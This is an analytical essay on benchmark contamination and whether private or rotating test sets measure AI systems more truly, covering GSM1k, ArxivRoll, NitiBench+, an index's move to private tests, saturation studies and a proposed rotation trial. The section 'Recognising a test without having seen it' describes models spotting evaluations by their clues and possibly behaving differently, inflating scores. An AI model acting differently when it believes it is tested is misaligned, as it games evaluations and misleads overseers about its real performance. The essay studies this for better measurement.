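A hidden test is worth the effort only if it gives a more accurate measure than a visible test of how the system handles new cases. Researchers can check this by scoring the same model on two equally hard tests, one its builders could have seen and one they couldn't. If the model does much better on the visible test, someone has probably coached it, deliberately or not. This comparison shows only the effect of secrecy, so to judge rotation, researchers would also have to compare a fixed hidden test with one that changes.

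### A private twin of a public maths test

GSM8K, one of the two tests in the study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, had been public for about three years by 2024, and many researchers suspected that models had learned its questions. To check, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wrote 1,205 new problems for a private counterpart, GSM1k, which they describe in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They did this at Scale AI, a training-data company with some interest in the result.

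The problem writers each saw three GSM8K problems and, without help from a language model, wrote new ones that needed the same number of steps. Other people then solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem on which their answer differed from the intended one. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed every check. The team then dropped 170 of those so that the remaining answers were about as large as GSM8K's.

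The comparison works only if the new test, GSM1k, is as hard as the old one, GSM8K. When Zhang and colleagues mixed one new problem with four old ones, people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Fourteen people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones in 15 minutes, a difference that chance could easily explain. Two language models trained on data from before GSM8K's release also did about equally well on both tests, but they were a poor check because they were much weaker than the models under study. If anything, GSM1k seems slightly easier, so difficulty is unlikely to explain a lower score on it.

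The worst models scored about eight points lower on GSM1k than on the public GSM8K. At 80% accuracy, the gap for one model has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so chance could easily produce a two-point gap but almost certainly not an eight-point one. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did better on GSM8K, whatever its size or release date, and this pattern is more convincing than any single result. Several little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard also did much worse on GSM1k.

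The leading models of the time, including Gemini, GPT and Claude models, had little or no gap. Their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough at arithmetic to solve new problems even if they had seen the old ones. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for just its largest model.

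They also measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K's test questions. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, which suggests that some had partly memorised the test. The squared rank correlation was only 0.36, so other causes may also have contributed, such as training on problems that closely resemble GSM8K's.

A coached model could still be fairly capable. Phi-2 scored six points lower on the private test but still solved more than half the problems on it, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which is over 25 times its size. Deliberate coaching can have a much larger effect. Liang and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Yang and colleagues in which fine-tuning brought a 13-billion-parameter Llama model to roughly GPT-4's level on tests such as MMLU.

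GSM1k also can't detect task specialisation. Training on maths problems, which closed the gap between newer and older models in the study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, raises scores on both a public test and a private test built to match it. The difference between the two scores therefore reflects only coaching specific to the public questions.

To test proprietary models, Zhang and colleagues had to send their questions to the companies that host them. They believed that providers typically don't train on such data, but they kept a small reserve of checked problems in case of a leak. They also promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, or sooner if three open models with different origins reached 95%. The best models had passed 95% on GSM8K by June 2024, so these results are dated. They are evidence that a secret test can reveal inflated scores, but not evidence about rotation, because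 the questions stayed the same throughout.

The refund company could write a private set of tasks to match its development tasks. At a pass rate of 40%, it would need about 590 tasks in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting an eight-point gap between the two scores.

### Does a gap on fresh questions measure coaching?

Some researchers have compared public questions with fresh ones, which is closer to rotation. Zhang and colleagues describe work by Srivastava and colleagues, who wrote maths problems as programs that fill in new numbers for each evaluation. The results suggested substantial contamination on MATH, another public maths test, even among leading models.

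This seems to conflict with the GSM1k result. MATH is harder than GSM8K, so memorization may have helped the leading models more on MATH than on GSM8K problems, which they could easily solve anyway. New numbers can also make a problem harder, for instance by turning a whole-number answer into a fraction.

ArxivRoll, the benchmark that Liang and colleagues build from new research papers, compares public and private tests with a "rugged score". For a pair of tests in the same field, with public score P and private score S, it is

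2(P − S)/(P + S)

and the full score averages this over several pairs, then adds a similar term for tests that have no partner. A model that scores 80% on a public maths test and 40% on ArxivRoll's maths questions gets 0.67. A model with 45% and 40% gets 0.12.

Liang and colleagues interpret a high rugged score as a sign that public results overestimate the model. But their private questions involve reordering sentences, filling gaps or choosing the next passage, while a public maths test involves solving problems. A model that had never seen either test could get 0.67 simply because it is better at solving problems than at reordering sentences. The answer format can also raise the score. Qwen3-14B got only about 5% on some ArxivRoll questions, probably because of the limit on answer length. If it had got 80% on the public test, its rugged score would be 1.76 out of a maximum of 2.

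Liang and colleagues also offer a version that uses each model's rank among the tested models instead of its accuracy. This removes the effect of any difference in difficulty that applies equally to all models. If a model ranks second on the public test and ninth on the private one, it may have been coached more than the other models. But this version can't detect coaching that raised every model's public score by a similar amount. A model can also drop in rank because the private test measures a different skill.

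To check that ArxivRoll measures something useful, Liang and colleagues compared its rankings with Chatbot Arena's, which are based on user votes. The rank correlation was 0.76 for reordering sentences, 0.73 for choosing the next passage and 0.61 for filling gaps. The fresh questions therefore measure some of what users value. To show that they do so better than public tests, one would need to calculate the same correlations for those tests.

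Splitting one pool of questions into a hidden test and a practice set, as NitiBench+ does, avoids most of these problems. Models score nearly the same on its two sets, which suggests that the sets are equally hard. This doesn't show that hidden scores are truer, because the models presumably predate the practice set's release, so their developers couldn't have coached them on it.

The comparison also can't reveal contamination that affects both sets. A model trained on the court rulings that Akarajaradwong and colleagues used would score too high on both. Such training probably helped few of the open-weight models, since only five could recall any Thai law without a search tool. An in-house test has the same weakness if its tasks come from old complaints already in the training data.

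Another NitiBench+ experiment supports refreshing tasks for a reason unrelated to coaching. Akarajaradwong and colleagues found that 50.7% of 156,650 Thai court decisions cite law that has since changed. They gave 13 models the legal sections relevant to each case, either as they stood on the day of the decision or in the current version, and graded the answers against the original ruling. On a ten-point scale, scores were 0.25 points lower with the current text where the law had been amended and 0.79 points lower where it had been repealed.

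The loss on amended law came from changes to the rule itself. Scores fell by 0.45 points on the 428 questions where the rule had changed, but didn't fall on the 331 where only the wording had changed. So a model that correctly applies today's law loses marks on an old answer key. If a new returns policy makes 10% of the refund company's approved answers wrong, an agent that follows the policy and handles 40% of cases correctly will score about 36%, even if no task has leaked.

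### When an index moves to private tests

Artificial Analysis announced version 5 of its Intelligence Index on 27 October 2026. It had already added private test sets in version 4.2, which it said was "to prevent gaming". According to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, 60% of version 5's weight comes from private test sets or hidden answers, and the gap between the top model and the best open model grew from 3 points to 12.

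Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the nine tests and their weights. AA-Briefcase and AutomationBench-AA, which test office work, use private tasks and together count for 20%. FrontierCode 2.0, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* labels as private, adds 15%. CritPt, a physics test whose answers go to an official grading server, adds 10%. The remaining 15% is probably AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge.

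IT之家 concludes that the move to private questions removed points that models had gained by tuning to public ones. That may be part of the explanation, but the results on individual tests don't fit it well. IT之家 finds the gap most glaring on HLE-Diamond (1,000 difficult academic questions) and Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks), neither of which is private. On HLE-Diamond, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% and the open contender, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 37%. That test counts for 10% of the index, so it alone accounts for about three of the 12 points.

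On the private FrontierCode 2.0, the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28%, ahead of two proprietary models, Google's Gemini 4 Argon (25.7%) and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna (25.2%), although Claude Opus 5.5 came first. If coaching on public questions were the main cause of the wider gap, open models should have done relatively well on the public tests and badly on the private ones.

Version 5 also changed what the index measures. It gives more weight to long tasks that require the model to use tools. FrontierCode 2.0 tests whether a project's maintainer would accept a change to the code, while older tests check only whether the code works. Failing any essential check scores zero. Even a model that nobody has coached can be good at short questions and poor at a long assignment.

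The 12-point figure also depends on which models count as open. It compares Claude Opus 5.5, at 58, with Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 46, but Kimi's developer hadn't yet released the model's weights when the article appeared. The best models with released weights scored 32, a gap of 26 points. The article doesn't name the models behind the earlier 3-point gap. On 28 October, the day after the launch, Artificial Analysis announced Gemini 4 Carbon as the new leader, so the 12-point figure applies to the ranking at launch.

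To isolate coaching, Artificial Analysis would have to score open and proprietary models on public and private halves of the same test. Suppose open models average 50% on the public half and 42% on the private half, while proprietary models average 60% and 58%. Open models then drop six points more than proprietary ones when the questions are secret. A harder private half can't easily explain that extra drop, because it should affect both groups.

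Artificial Analysis already runs a test with public and private scenarios, ITBench-AA, in which models diagnose computer failures. It has only 59 scenarios. If about half are private, the gap between a single model's public and private scores could have a standard error of around 13 points, so the comparison would need many models and would still be rough.

### Why private tests may wear out just as fast

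Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied saturation, the point at which a test can no longer separate the best models. They found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and they advise benchmark creators not to rely on private test sets alone as a long-term defence.

They began with 190 benchmarks from 61 reports by large AI developers, kept those that appeared in at least five reports and had usable public results, and then added others to cover more languages and formats. The final sample has 60 text-based benchmarks. For each, they took the scores of the top five models and calculated

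R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE and saturation = exp(−R²)

where s₁ is the best score, s₅ the fifth best, and SE the standard error of the difference between them. Saturation is close to 1 if the top five scores are almost the same and close to 0 if they are far apart.

The standard error is unusual because the formula treats a test of n questions as if it had only √n. Akhtar and colleagues did this so that a few very large benchmarks wouldn't dominate the results. Suppose the top model scores 90% on a test of 1,000 questions and the fifth scores 88%. The adjusted formula gives a saturation of 0.94, in the study's highest category. Using all 1,000 questions would give 0.13, in the second lowest. When the researchers used the full question counts for the whole sample, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category, though their order remained similar.

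By the adjusted measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated. The share rose from 43% of benchmarks less than two years old to 55% of those more than five years old, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because more questions make the standard error in the formula smaller.

The comparison of private and public benchmarks includes only four private ones. The best possible result for secrecy would be that none of the four were saturated. If 29 of 60 benchmarks are saturated, four picked at random would all be unsaturated about 6% of the time, so even that result would narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold on this simple count. The study compares the saturation values themselves, which hold more information, but four benchmarks are still too few to establish or rule out a large benefit from secrecy.

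Saturation is also a poor measure of coaching. Suppose five agents truly pass 85% of refund requests and all score 85% on a hidden test. The test is completely saturated, but every score is true. If builders then coach one agent to 95% on a test of 200 tasks, the saturation value falls from 1 to about 0.45, so coaching makes the test look less saturated. Zhang and colleagues expected GSM1k to lose its usefulness too, because models would eventually find grade-school maths easy. A private test can give truer scores than a public one and still saturate just as quickly.

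The study by Akhtar and colleagues is more relevant to how long a hidden test stays useful. They argue that secrecy doesn't stop scores from converging once developers know what kind of questions to expect, which fits the experiments on task specialisation.

Akhtar and colleagues recommend regular refreshes, including rotating hidden subsets. The recommendation is plausible, but it doesn't follow from their measurements, because they didn't compare rotating benchmarks with fixed ones. Their examples of designs that resist saturation include Dynabench, which keeps collecting new questions, and BIG-Bench, a broad test collection. BIG-Bench was not in their sample because it lacked suitable leaderboard data.

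### Recognising a test without having seen it

A model can behave differently in a test even if nobody has leaked the tasks. Meta reported in April 2026 that its model Muse Spark flagged public benchmarks as likely evaluations 19.8% of the time, against 2.0% for internal ones. Some of that difference may come from the model remembering published questions. Public benchmarks also tend to have a recognisable style, such as lettered answer options or fixed answer-formatting instructions, so the two figures don't isolate the effect of secrecy.

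An agent can recognise a hidden task by clues such as mock order numbers that all begin with 999. It might also notice that a customer states every relevant fact in the first message or that the date never changes.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the agent does. As an extreme case, suppose the refund agent passes every task it recognises and 40% of the others. Recognising 2.0% of tasks would add about 1.2 points to its score, while recognising 19.8% would add about 12. The true effect is probably smaller, since an agent that recognises a test may still fail it. But counts of what a model flags can miss cases where it reacts to a clue without mentioning it. The evaluators could check whether hidden tasks stand out by mixing a few with copies of real requests and asking reviewers, or another model, to pick them out, much as Zhang and colleagues did with their maths problems.

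### What a trial of rotation would need

None of these studies compares a development team whose hidden test rotates with one whose hidden test stays the same. Experiments with coding agents, such as *AgentSWE*, are closer to a company's situation because the builders and the test belong to the same project. They are evidence for keeping some tasks hidden, but they don't show whether changing them would have helped further.

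The refund company could run a small trial with twenty coding agents as the builders. Each agent would start from the same version and work for ten rounds, getting a score on 50 hidden tasks after each round. The evaluators would score ten of the agents on the same 50 tasks every time and the other ten on a new 50 each time. They would then test all twenty final versions on a sealed set of tasks that they had never used to score any builder.

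Each agent with a fixed test should have its own random set of 50 tasks. If all ten shared one set, an unusually easy set would raise all their scores, and that would look like overfitting. The evaluators would compare each agent's last reported score with its score on the sealed set. If the gap is larger with fixed tasks, rotation has made the reported scores truer. With ten agents in each group, the difference between the two average gaps would have a standard error of about three points, so the trial could reliably detect an effect of about nine points.

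The sealed scores themselves would show whether rotation also leads to better products. It might not, because new tasks make it harder for a builder to tell a small improvement from an easier set of tasks, and so the builder might discard useful changes. A trial that measured only the gap between reported and sealed scores would not detect this.
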